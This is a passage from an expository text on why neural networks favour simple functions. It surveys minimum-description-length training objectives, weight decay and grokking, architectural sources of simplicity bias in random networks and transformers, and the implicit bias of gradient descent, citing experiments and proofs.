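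The tasks were mostly formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The language aⁿbⁿ contains every string of n a's followed by n b's, such as aaabbb. A network that predicts the next symbol has to count the a's to know when the b's will end. After training on 500 strings with n up to 22, the best evolved network made no mistakes on about a thousand larger values of n, when scored only on the symbols that the rule determines. It has a single counter, which rises by 1 for every a and falls by 1 for every b. The network is so small that Lan and colleagues could prove from its weights that it works for every n.

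Lan and colleagues proved similar results for several other tasks, including the addition of binary numbers. The evolved network learned to add without errors from the 100 pairs of numbers up to 10. The best of 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks, trained by gradient descent on the same pairs, got 74.9% of test cases right. The gap varied by task. On aⁿbⁿ, the best standard network reached 99.8%. On Dyck-1, the language of correctly nested brackets of one kind, they counted the steps at which a network gave every illegal next symbol a probability below 0.5%. After training on 500 strings, the evolved network did this at 100% of steps and the best standard network at 10.8%.

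The search sometimes missed networks with better MDL scores. With only 100 training strings from the language aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the evolved network reached 96.5%, below the 99.8% of the best standard network. The network evolved from 500 strings would have had a better MDL score on those 100 strings too, but the search didn't find it. The clearest failure was on Dyck-2, a language of correctly nested round and square brackets. A network for this language needs a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Lan and colleagues built one by hand that scored 147,804 bits. Even with twice as many populations, the search ended at a worse score of 148,497 bits, with a network that sometimes failed to match the brackets. They suggest that a stack may only be useful once it is complete, so the search could not reach it through a series of small improvements.

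### A correct counter that standard losses reject

Lan, Chemla and Katzir then asked whether standard training fails on aⁿbⁿ because of the optimiser or the objective. They set the weights of an LSTM, a common recurrent network with a built-in memory, by hand so that it counts correctly for any n. They also trained LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations, varying the penalty, the amount of data, the initial weights and other settings.

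The best trained network, chosen by its performance on held-out strings, scored 77.3% on strings with n from 1 to 1,500. It had seen strings with n up to 21 and made no counting errors up to n = 72. At n = 73, it began to accept strings with one b missing.

Without a penalty, the two networks have nearly the same training loss, so the penalty determines which ranks higher. With the weakest L2 penalty tested, the lowest loss near the hand-built network was about 37,200, compared with about 42 near the trained network. The hand-built network does so badly because it has weights of 127 and 254. It needs them because an LSTM counts by opening and closing gates, and a gate needs a large input to open or close completely. L1 also ranks the hand-built network far below the trained one, even though the hand-built network is correct, so the failure is in the scoring. The MDL score reverses the order,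 with about 3,900 bits for the hand-built network and 5,900 for the trained one.

Lan and colleagues also measured the losses of networks close to the correct one. With L1 or L2, some of these neighbours had lower losses than the correct network but made more mistakes, while under MDL the correct network had the lowest score. The MDL result is weaker than it looks, because the hand-built weights are whole numbers and almost any small random change turns them into fractions with long codes. Nearly any network with round weights would beat its neighbours under this code. The comparison with the trained network also slightly favours the hand-built one, since nothing in gradient descent steers weights towards round numbers. The case against L1 and L2 does not depend on the code, although Lan and colleagues acknowledge that these penalties might have a better minimum, with perfect performance,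 in a region they did not examine.

### Starting from a perfect network

Abudy and colleagues extended the test to six languages: aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Dyck-1, Dyck-2, nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a toy version of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language they had a small recurrent network, either found by an earlier search or built by hand, that predicts the next symbol with exactly the right probabilities. They included this network at the start of the search. If the objective is sound, the search should keep it or find one at least as good.

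In one experiment, the genetic algorithm could change both the architecture and the weights, and in another, only the weights. The table gives the percentage by which the final network's loss on test strings exceeded the theoretical minimum. The number before the slash is for architecture and weights, and the number after it is for weights only.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
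| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 11.4 / 0.1 | 13.0 / 0.2 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 3.2 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 7.5 / 1.1 | 10.7 / 1.2 | 15.1 / 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 16.1 / 2.8 | 21.3 / 11.2 | 12.5 / 19.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 1.4 / 5.1 | 7.0 / 21.3 |
| Toy English | 2.0 / 0.8 | 12.6 / 12.7 | 21.0 / 39.3 | 39.4 / 38.4 |

MDL stayed within 2% of the minimum throughout, whereas L2 was as much as 39.3% above it. The search began with the right network but left it because L1 and L2 gave better scores to networks that fitted the training sample more closely. A failure to find the right network therefore cannot explain these losses. On the two easiest languages, however, all the methods did about equally well when only the weights could change.

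MDL often made the networks smaller as well. The perfect network for nested sums shrank from 967 bits to 431 with no loss of accuracy. On Dyck-2, however, the final network had a better MDL score than the perfect one, even though its predictions were 2% worse. It took 327 bits instead of 579 and needed only about 9 more bits for the training data. An MDL score should behave this way when data are limited. The extra bits grow with the data, and with about thirty times as many strings they would outweigh the saving. But a perfect network doesn't always have the best MDL score, so Abudy and colleagues overstate their result when they claim that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations.

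In their last experiment, Abudy and colleagues trained the perfect networks further by gradient descent. They could do this for only three languages, because the other networks contain units with no usable gradient. The networks got worse under both the L1 and L2 penalties. On Dyck-1, the test loss rose from 0.8% above the minimum to 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2, but only to 1.0% with no penalty. They tried only one fairly strong setting of each penalty (λ = 1), so a weaker one might have done less damage. They couldn't run MDL because it is not differentiable. Their claim that MDL works independently of the optimisation algorithm has therefore not been tested with gradient descent, which almost everyone uses.

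The genetic algorithm also takes a lot of computation. Each run used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, even though the networks had a few dozen units at most, while the gradient descent experiments finished in under an hour on a personal computer. Abudy and colleagues suggest looking for differentiable approximations to MDL.

### A description-length objective for transformers

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, by Peter Shaw and colleagues at Google DeepMind, provides such an objective for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It first proves that there is a family of priors over transformer weights whose best two-part score comes within a constant of the best score any program could achieve, as the limits on time and memory rise. Like the constant in the invariance theorem, this one does not depend on the data but may be large.

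To build such a prior in their proof, Shaw and colleagues start with a universal computer that has limited steps and memory. They use ALTA, a compiler that translates programs into transformer weights, to construct a transformer that imitates this computer. Most of its weights act as an interpreter, and the program is stored in extra tokens placed before the input. More steps require more layers, and longer programs require more tokens. The prior gives the weights that encode a program of z bits a probability of 2^−z, and all other weights zero. The network's description length under this prior is then exactly the length of its program.

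Gradient descent could do nothing with this prior, because almost every setting of the weights has probability zero. Shaw and colleagues therefore prove the same guarantee for a smoother objective that builds on Hinton and van Camp's idea. Training adjusts a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The loss is

KL(distribution of the weights ‖ prior) + expected bits for the labels.

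The penalty on the network is the KL divergence between the distribution of its weights and the prior. A weight that the network does not need can keep the same distribution as the prior and add no penalty. The prior is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell curves whose positions, widths and heights are also adjusted during training. A group of weights shares one mixture, so the penalty is low if the weights gather around a few common values.

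Suppose that half the weights in a group lie close to −1 and half close to +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the prior has two equally narrow bell curves at −1 and +1, each weight takes 1 bit to encode, because the code only has to pick one of the two curves. If the prior is a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as in weight decay, each weight takes about 6.6 bits. Shaw and colleagues show that with a fixed prior of this kind, the bound on the number of bits needed to describe the network is several times the length of the program. If the code also has to describe all the extra tokens, including the unused ones, the number of bits grows with the size of the network instead of the length of the program it runs.

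Shaw and colleagues tested the objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a binary string has an odd number of 1s. The training set had 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 digits, and the test strings had 21 to 40. The transformer had 42 layers, enough to handle one digit per layer. For the hand-built version, they wrote a program that goes through the string and flips a stored bit at every 1, then used ALTA to translate the program into weights.

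| Starting weights | Objective | Cost of the network (bits) | Cost of the training labels (bits) | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks were right on every training string. On longer strings, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy, training with the new objective from random weights helped very little. But the hand-built network's score on that objective, where lower is better, is less than a thousandth of the trained network's. The objective therefore strongly favors the right solution, and the search missed it by a wide margin. Shaw and colleagues used Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. When they replaced it with plain SGD, the score fell only to 2.4 million bits, and accuracy on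 longer strings dropped to 49.6%.

To find the cause, they used a much smaller network with 16 hidden units, which only had to copy four binary digits. A hand-built solution took about 99 bits in total, while the best result from random weights took 337. When the loss included the network's bit count at full strength, training ended with a network that took 3 bits and had learned almost nothing. The labels then needed so many bits that the total rose to about 2,640.

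The learned prior could have up to three separate peaks, and the hand-built solution used narrow, distinct ones. During training from random weights, the prior collapsed into a single broad peak. It then resembled the prior behind weight decay, and the weights lost the advantage of sharing a few exact values. The collapse may reinforce itself. Random weights are spread out, so a broad peak describes them best, and under a broad peak no weight gains much from moving towards a common value. Shaw and colleagues call the collapse only one potential cause, and they did not test whether preventing it would solve the problem.

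Abudy and colleagues argue that gradient descent cannot make up for a flawed objective. That seems right, but Shaw and colleagues' results suggest that gradient descent can still fail to find a good solution when the objective is better. The evidence is still thin, since it comes from two toy tasks and Shaw and colleagues tried only some of the ways to initialise the mixtures. They also note that their guarantee applies to large networks and complex data, so a small parity task may not be where the objective works best.

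### Weight decay and grokking

Weight decay looks like a poor measure of simplicity in these experiments, but in Furman's example of addition modulo 113, it drove the late switch from memorising to calculating. Researchers call such a delayed jump in accuracy "grokking", a name Alethea Power and colleagues introduced in 2022.

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on a fifth of all sums modulo 97. In one typical run, a two-layer network had learned all its training sums after 1,000 steps but got about 20% of the others right. It passed 99% on those after 33,000 steps. Of five such networks that differed only in their random seed, three generalised between 20,000 and 32,000 steps after memorising the training sums, one took 210,000 steps, and one did not generalise within the 400,000 steps allowed. Manir and Rupa found that the strength of weight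 decay mattered more than the architecture, and that only a narrow range of strengths worked.

Other experiments have found the same pattern. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with 12,000 weights learned addition modulo 10. It grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 27% at a strength of 0.01, in 90% at 0.1 and in none at 1.0. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for addition modulo 23. Some networks only memorised the training data, some grokked, some never fitted the training data, and others fitted it only temporarily. The right strength of weight decay depends on the task, the network and the learning rate, so a designer who uses it to obtain the general rule has to find that strength by trial and error.

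The usual explanation is that the general method needs smaller weights than memorising does. Once a network has fitted all its training sums, the loss hardly changes, and weight decay slowly moves the weights towards the general method. If this is right, weight decay helps because the simple rule for modular addition happens to need smaller weights. But in the LSTM that counts a's and b's, the exact rule needs weights of 127 and more, so the same penalty favours a worse network.

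Several recent papers dispute that weight decay is necessary for grokking. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that networks without it often fail to grok because of rounding errors. A network that has memorised its training set can still lower its loss by multiplying all its output scores by a constant, which leaves its answers unchanged. The scores keep growing, and the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities, adds up their exponentials. If a wrong answer scores 17 points below the right one, it contributes e^−17, or about 0.00000004, relative to the right answer's 1. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sum to exactly 1. When this happens for all the wrong answers, the loss is zero, the gradient from the right answer vanishes, and the network stops learning from that example.

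Prieto and colleagues tested this by replacing the softmax with a function that grows linearly instead of exponentially. Networks that had been stuck at chance level on sums modulo 113 then grokked without a regulariser, while their weights grew substantially. In a separate test, the researchers removed the part of each update that only scales up the scores, and the networks generalised with almost no delay. On this account, weight decay helps in part by keeping the scores small enough for learning to continue, which has little to do with simplicity. However, the new function changes the loss, so it may introduce its own bias.

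*When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, in networks trained with Adam whose weights grew throughout. This contradicts the view that the weights must shrink before a network can generalise. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that grokking occurs without weight decay in a simplified model. In that model, regularisation changes how long generalisation is delayed and can prevent the network from ever reaching a given accuracy.

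The evidence that grokking does not strictly require weight decay is fairly strong, because it includes a proof for a simplified model as well as experiments by separate groups. Weight decay still has a large effect in ordinary training, as the rise from 20% to 90% of runs shows. But in the runs that grok without it, memorising and the general rule both fit the training data, and the objective contains no penalty that favours one over the other. The preference for the general rule must then come from another part of training, such as the architecture, the initial weights or the update algorithm.

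## How does a network's architecture create a bias towards simple functions?

A network's architecture can influence generalisation in two ways. It can rule out some functions, in which case the designers know exactly what bias they have built in. It can also allow many more settings of the weights to compute some functions than others. Much of the simplicity bias of neural networks seems to come from this imbalance, which nobody specified as a prior.

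### Building in a symmetry

Suppose a layer turns a row of six pixels into a row of six numbers. If each output has a separate weight for each pixel, the layer has 36 weights and has to learn separately how to treat a bright spot at each position. A convolutional layer might instead compute each output from only the pixel at the same position and the two next to it, using the same three weights at every position. With weights 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the row 0 0 1 0 0 0 becomes 0 3 2 1 0 0. If the bright pixel moves one place to the right, the output pattern does too, giving 0 0 3 2 1 0.

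A function f is equivariant to a transformation T if f(T(x)) = T(f(x)), so that transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. It is invariant if the output does not change, so that f(T(x)) = f(x). Except at the edges, the convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts for any values of its three weights, so training cannot destroy this property. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a convolutional network as a fully connected one with some weights removed and others forced to be equal. Other equivariant networks build in other symmetries, such as rotation, which is useful for molecules because rotating a molecule does not change its chemistry. According to Goldblum and colleagues, a few lines of code can express many of these symmetries.

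Even an exact constraint can fail in practice. Aliasing, a distortion that arises when a layer samples an image too coarsely, breaks convolutional networks' equivariance to shifts. Wilson cites a finding that vision transformers, which have no such constraint, can be more equivariant to shifts after training than convolutional networks.

Simplicity in general is harder to impose than a symmetry. A function either has a given symmetry or lacks it, and the designer can often enforce the symmetry with equations between weights, such as setting two weights equal. Simplicity is a matter of degree, so the designer would have to choose a limit, such as K(f) below 1,000 bits, and would need to know in advance how complex the right function is. No known equations between the weights express such a limit, and no algorithm can check it in general.

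Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested the effect of discarding every solution above a chosen level of complexity. They used functions small enough that they could estimate the complexity of each one. When the limit was below the complexity of the target function, which the learners were meant to learn, they usually could not fit the training data. Their errors on new inputs were lowest when the limit exactly matched the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, errors grew steadily for a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data, but hardly changed for a network with a strong simplicity bias. That network's preference for simple functions had the same effect as a well-chosen limit, without anyone having to guess the right level.

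### Soft biases

Wilson calls a preference of this kind a soft inductive bias. It favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, but excludes none of them. His main example is a polynomial of high degree with the loss

−log P(data | w) + Σ γ^j × w_j²,

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is a number greater than 1. With γ = 2, the penalty multiplies the squared coefficient of x by 2 and that of x^10 by 1,024. If the data lie on a straight line, all the coefficients above the first power can stay at zero. If the data follow a more complicated curve, the better fit can outweigh the penalty. Wilson compared polynomials on three problems with different amounts of data. A polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that grew with the degree did at least as well in every case as ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15.

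Designers can soften a symmetry in the same way. They could start with a fully connected network and penalise both differences between weights that a convolutional network would force to be equal and the size of any weights it would leave out. Wilson describes a more practical version, called residual pathway priors. A soft bias towards rotational symmetry often worked as well on molecules as an exact constraint, and it worked much better than the constraint on data with only an approximate symmetry or none.

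Goldblum and colleagues applied this principle to whole networks. They trained a small convolutional network, which does well on small image datasets, and a large vision transformer, which does well on large ones. They averaged the two networks' outputs and penalised the share given to the transformer. The combination performed well on both small and large datasets.

Wilson concludes that hard constraints are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. His examples support this when the data's symmetry is uncertain. But when a symmetry is known to be exact, a hard constraint excludes nothing useful. It also guarantees that the symmetry holds on inputs unlike any in the training set, whereas a soft bias does not.

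To explain why a very flexible model can generalise at all, Wilson uses an old result from learning theory. Let P(h) be any prior over hypotheses that was fixed before the data arrived. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h satisfies

error on new cases ≤ error on n training cases + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n).

Suppose an engineer compresses a trained network to 8,000 bits and uses a prior that gives it probability 2^−8000. At 95% confidence, the network's error on new cases exceeds its training error by at most 24 percentage points with 50,000 training examples, and by at most 5 with a million. The formula for this bound does not include the number of weights. The bound holds whether or not training uses this prior, so it explains why a compressible network that fits the data will generalise, but not why training would produce one.

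### From weights to functions

Part of the explanation may lie in the parameter-function map, which matches each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. The whole map can be shown for a single artificial neuron with two binary inputs, which outputs 1 if w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + b is greater than 0, and otherwise 0. If w1, w2 and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, the neuron has 27 possible settings. Two binary inputs allow 16 possible functions, because each of the four input pairs can have the output 0 or 1.

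Only two of the 16 functions are constant, so a random choice among functions would give a constant one time in eight. But 16 of the 27 weight settings compute a constant function. Another 11 functions, such as "x1 and x2", are each computed by one setting. No setting computes the remaining three, which include "exactly one of the inputs is 1". So a uniform prior over the weights gives a very uneven prior over functions.

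A single neuron cannot compute every function, so part of this unevenness comes from its limited capacity. Mingard and colleagues studied a fully connected network with 10 layers of 40 units, which is large enough to compute every function of seven binary inputs. They drew 100 million random settings of its weights and recorded which functions appeared. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If all of them were equally likely, even one repetition in the sample would be extremely improbable.

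To measure complexity, they used a Lempel–Ziv method, which reads the list of 128 digits and counts the new patterns it meets. A repetitive list contains few new patterns and scores low. This gives a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and Mingard and colleagues report that other stand-ins gave similar results. The probability P(f) that random weights compute a function f roughly obeyed

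P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K(f) + b),

where K(f) is the measured complexity and a and b are constants. The most probable functions were therefore simple ones.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) connects such results to generalisation bounds by treating a function's probability under random weights as the prior that controls complexity. For a network that fits all 64 of its training examples, the bound above limits the error to 36% at 95% confidence if random weights compute the network's function once in a million draws. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, the limit would be 85%, which is a higher error than guessing would give.

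### From order to chaos

To test whether a bias towards simplicity causes generalisation or only correlates with it, Mingard and colleagues needed to change the bias while keeping the rest of the network the same. They did this by using the tanh activation, a smooth curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and varying σw, the spread of the random weights. When σw is small, similar inputs become more similar from layer to layer, which physicists call the ordered regime. When σw is large, small differences grow until similar inputs receive unrelated outputs, which is the chaotic regime. An infinitely deep network switches between the regimes at σw = 1. With 10 layers the change is gradual, and the distribution of complexities began to shift noticeably at about 1.5.

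One experiment compared networks with σw = 1 and σw = 8 on targets of different complexity. Each network was trained on the correct outputs for 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. On simple targets, the networks with σw = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σw = 8. On very complex targets, both did badly. The networks with σw = 1 usually learned functions simpler than the target, while those with σw = 8 usually learned more complex ones.

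The chaotic network still strongly favoured individual simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gave the simplest ones about 10^25 times the average probability. But the number of functions grows roughly as 2^K with their complexity K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and random weights produce every level of complexity about equally often. This is close to what they measured at σw = 1. If the probability instead falls only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 are together about 65,000 (2^16) times as likely as functions of complexity 20. A slightly weaker bias can therefore mean that random weights almost always produce a complicated function.

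Mingard and colleagues then used Bayes' rule to predict what training would produce. They grouped the functions by complexity and calculated

P(K | m examples) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m.

The prior, P(K), is measured from random weights alone. The likelihood is the chance, (1 − ε)^m, that a function with error rate ε matches all m training examples. A function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs has a 19% chance of matching 16 examples, but only a 0.1% chance of matching 64. The calculation based ε(K) on the five functions of each complexity K that came closest to the target. It used no information from training, because the prior depends only on the network and the likelihood only on the data.

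They compared these predictions with 1,000 training runs from different random starts, using a variant of SGD. The predictions matched the main features of the results for both values of σw, several targets and different training set sizes. In this small system, the architecture and the spread of the initial weights largely determined how complex the learned function was. This does not establish how closely gradient descent samples from this prior in general.

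### What the reviewers objected

The journal's published *Peer Review File* shows sharp disagreement over how much can be learned from such a small system. One reviewer called the network "extremely unrealistic" and proposed a title limiting the claim to 10-layer networks with seven Boolean inputs. Mingard and colleagues answered that physicists learned a great deal about magnets from the Ising model, which leaves out most details of real materials. They also added a test with 128 inputs, which allow 2^(2^128) possible functions. An ordinary network still generalised on simple targets and failed on complex ones, while networks with a slightly larger σw did not generalise at all.

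Another reviewer asked what the work added to existing theory. In that theory, infinitely wide networks are equivalent to kernel methods, which are simpler and whose errors mathematicians can calculate. The reply was that these calculations give a network's error on a particular task but do not explain why the network's bias suits that task. The reviewer accepted this answer and recommended publication. A third reviewer had supported the paper from the start but asked for statistical tests of how well the predictions matched the results of training. The final version includes these tests.

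Mingard and colleagues also trained wider networks on more realistic data, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Increasing σw or the number of layers made generalisation worse, and random networks with a larger σw computed more complex functions of the MNIST images. When they replaced 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the networks with a strong bias towards simple functions lost some of their advantage. These patterns agree with the Boolean results. But the image functions were too large for them to calculate the likelihood, so they could not repeat their most convincing test, which used random networks to predict trained ones.

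### A proof for layered logic

These experiments show that the bias exists but don't explain where it comes from. Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, worked out the exact distribution of functions for a simpler machine. It has k binary inputs and n layers of k nodes, with one output node on top. Each node applies a randomly chosen Boolean function to all k values in the layer below. With two inputs and one layer, the machine has three nodes, each with one of 16 functions, so there are 4,096 possible machines. "Always true" and "always false" each come from 680 of these machines, "a and b" from 216, and "exactly one of a and b" from 168. An even spread would give each of the 16 possible output functions 256 machines.

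The reason is that a layer can merge inputs but never separate them again. If two different inputs produce the same values in one layer, all the layers above treat them identically. Mathematically, an extra layer at the bottom sends each of the 2^k possible inputs to a randomly chosen row of the old truth table, the list of outputs for all inputs. If the old table had i ones among its L = 2^k rows, the new one has j ones with the probability

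C(L, j) × (i/L)^j × (1 − i/L)^(L−j),

where C(L, j) is the number of ways to choose j rows out of L. The number of ones therefore drifts at random from layer to layer until it reaches 0 or L, where it stays.

Before that happens, every number of ones between 1 and L − 1 becomes about equally likely. With seven inputs, only 128 functions have a single 1, while about 2.4 × 10^37 have exactly 64. The two groups have about the same total probability, so a particular function with a single 1 is about 2 × 10^35 times as likely as a particular function with 64.

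Fink proves that the probability of a function depends only on how many ones its truth table contains, which is a narrower result than the bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity he presents it as. With seven inputs, the function that copies the first input, the parity function and a vast number of functions with no short description all have 64 ones, so Fink's machine computes each of them with the same probability. The machine favours lopsided functions, which are compressible, but it does not favour balanced functions with short programs over other balanced functions. Its nodes can also compute any Boolean function, unlike the neurons of a network. Fink conjectures that irreversible local rules lead to simplicity in general.

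Even where depth favours simple functions, a designer cannot keep adding layers to get a better simplicity prior, because too much depth destroys the useful part of the bias. *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (Fink, 2026) shows that the bias peaks at a depth proportional to 2^k, after which the machine computes almost nothing but constants. For six inputs, an earlier draft, *Why AI works* (Fink, 2026), gives the combined probability of the two constant functions as 0.2% with 9 layers, about 60% with 81 and 97% with 243.

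### Designs without a simplicity bias

Extra layers made the functions in Fink's machine simpler, but they pushed the tanh networks of Mingard and colleagues further into chaos. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues investigated which components cause such differences in *Neural Redshift* (2024). They gave networks random weights, computed their outputs on a regular grid of inputs and measured how complex the resulting pattern was. With two inputs, the pattern is a greyscale picture, which may vary smoothly or look like static. Their three measures of complexity agreed closely: the frequencies of the waves needed to build the pattern, the degree of the polynomials needed to build it, and how well a Lempel–Ziv method compressed it.

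| Component | Complexity of the functions that random networks compute |
|---|---|
| ReLU activation | Low at any depth and any size of the weights |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activation | Rises steeply with depth and with the size of the weights |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Very low at any depth |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range | No longer depends on the size of the weights |
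| Multiplying internal values by each other | Rises, even with ReLU |
| More units per layer | No effect |

The result for ReLU occurs because multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10 without changing the function's shape. Multiplying a tanh's input by 10 turns its gentle curve into something close to a step, and many layers of steps can produce a very jagged function.

Teney and colleagues built a network with no bias towards low or high frequencies. It adds up waves of every frequency, and its weights set their strengths and positions. When the weights are random, the resulting function typically looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but Teney and colleagues found it practically useless because it isn't biased towards any level of complexity. It fits its training data, but nothing guides its predictions on other inputs, much like the learners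 in the no-free-lunch theorem.

These results help to answer an objection in the chapter *Solomonoff induction*. Every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so every predictor has some simplicity bias, and we learn almost nothing from the statement that neural networks favour simplicity unless it specifies a measure. Mingard et al. and Teney et al. chose their measures independently of the networks, and some of the networks favoured complexity. Experiments can therefore refute the claim, although it applies only to the measures used in these studies.

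Simplicity bias is a property of particular network designs. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation are popular partly because they create this bias, since researchers keep the components that work. They also found that a network's complexity before training correlates strongly with its complexity afterwards. Networks that favour complex functions did better on some tasks, including modular arithmetic, where standard networks often memorise the training examples long before they generalise. A designer can raise or lower the preferred complexity by changing the activation function and the size of the weights. But networks with the same preferred complexity can still favour quite different patterns, so this gives much less control than writing down a prior.

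### Language models and other transformers

A transformer's attention mechanism combines information from different parts of a text by multiplying internal values by each other, which increases complexity, while residual connections and layer normalisation keep complexity down. You can't tell from the table alone which effect is stronger. Teney and colleagues found that transformers with random weights generated sequences of low complexity, and that changes to the architecture could raise or lower it.

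Goldblum and colleagues found the same bias towards simplicity in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They gave the model random weights many times and had it generate one sequence of 10 binary symbols each time. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of its repeating block, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Sequences with short blocks were exponentially more frequent than those with long ones. The pretrained GPT-2 showed an even stronger preference for short blocks. This test covers only one very simple kind of regularity, and a model can pass it just by repeating itself.

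They used a richer measure for GPT-3, a larger model that they could study only after its training. They generated number sequences from formulas built with addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on for i = 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The complexity of a sequence was the length of the shortest formula that produced it. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity, which is not far from the Solomonoff prior. Larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. But GPT-3 had already been trained on a vast amount of text, in which simple sequences are presumably common, so the result describes its learned prior, and the architecture's contribution is unknown.

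Wilson takes the results for larger models as evidence that more parameters strengthen the bias towards compressible solutions, whereas Teney and colleagues found that extra width had no effect on the bias of random networks. Both can be right if the additional bias appears only during training, since random networks are untrained.

Sensitivity offers one way to apply the Boolean results to transformers. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped individually, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. With seven inputs, a constant function has an average sensitivity of 0, copying the first input has 1, a majority vote has about 2.2, and parity has 7, the maximum. A typical random function has about 3.5. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues,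 2022) reports that transformers favour functions with low average sensitivity. These include functions that depend on only a few inputs, because a function that depends on k inputs cannot have a sensitivity above k.

Copying one input and computing parity score the same on Fink's measure because their truth tables are equally balanced, but their sensitivities are 1 and 7. Parity's high sensitivity is also consistent with the earlier evidence that ordinary networks struggle with it, even though a short program can compute it. For a transformer, then, a "simple" function may be one whose output few individual inputs can change, rather than one with a short description.

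The evidence from random networks is much weaker for language models. Nobody can list the functions that a language model might compute on text, estimate the prior probability of each and compare the result with training, as Mingard and colleagues did for functions of seven inputs. They claim only to explain why networks with far more weights than training examples generalise at all, not why some designs generalise better than others. They expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias present at initialisation.

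## What does gradient descent add to the bias?

An architecture makes some functions more probable than others before training starts. Many settings of the weights fit the data, and gradient descent systematically favours some of them. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) calls this an implicit bias because it appears even when the training objective has no regulariser. Researchers disagree about how much it contributes to generalisation.

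### The nearest solution

Suppose a model's only training example pairs the input (1, 2) with the output 5, so its two weights have to satisfy w1 + 2 × w2 = 5. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w2 always changes twice as much as w1. Starting from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Starting from (1, 0), it ends at (1.8, 1.6), where the sum of squares is 5.8 instead of 5.

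Both runs end at the solution closest to where they started. Starting from zero therefore acts like a very weak penalty on the squared weights, as it did in the earlier network with two weights. A designer who wanted as few nonzero weights as possible might prefer (0, 2.5), which ignores the first input, but neither run ends there.

A different update rule gives a different solution. Suppose every weight moves by the same small amount at each step, and the gradient determines only whether each weight goes up or down. This is a simplified version of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. Starting from (0, 0), this rule ends near (1.67, 1.67), the solution that keeps the largest weight as small as possible.

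In classification, as in the grokking experiments without weight decay, a model that already gets every training example right can keep lowering its loss by making its weights larger. Suppose a model has to separate the numbers −3 and 0 from 4 and 9 with a threshold. Any threshold between 0 and 4 works. Once the model has found one and its weights grow, the loss on each example shrinks roughly as e^−m, where m measures how clearly the model gets that example right. An example with m = 10 affects the gradient about 22,000 times as much as one with m = 20, so the examples nearest the threshold soon dominate the gradient. The threshold moves towards 2, halfway between 0 and 4, whatever the starting weights.

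This is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent converges to it whenever a linear model can separate the classes. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists this result alongside the preference for small weights under squared error.

Neither result carries over directly to deep networks. *A Unifying View* points out that most theorems of this kind cover only one architecture, and that many assume training converges. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) describes an experiment that goes against a simple maximum-margin account. The networks could use either a feature that separated the classes with a single cut or one that needed several cuts. They relied on the single-cut feature even when it left a smaller margin.

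### Learning the simple parts first

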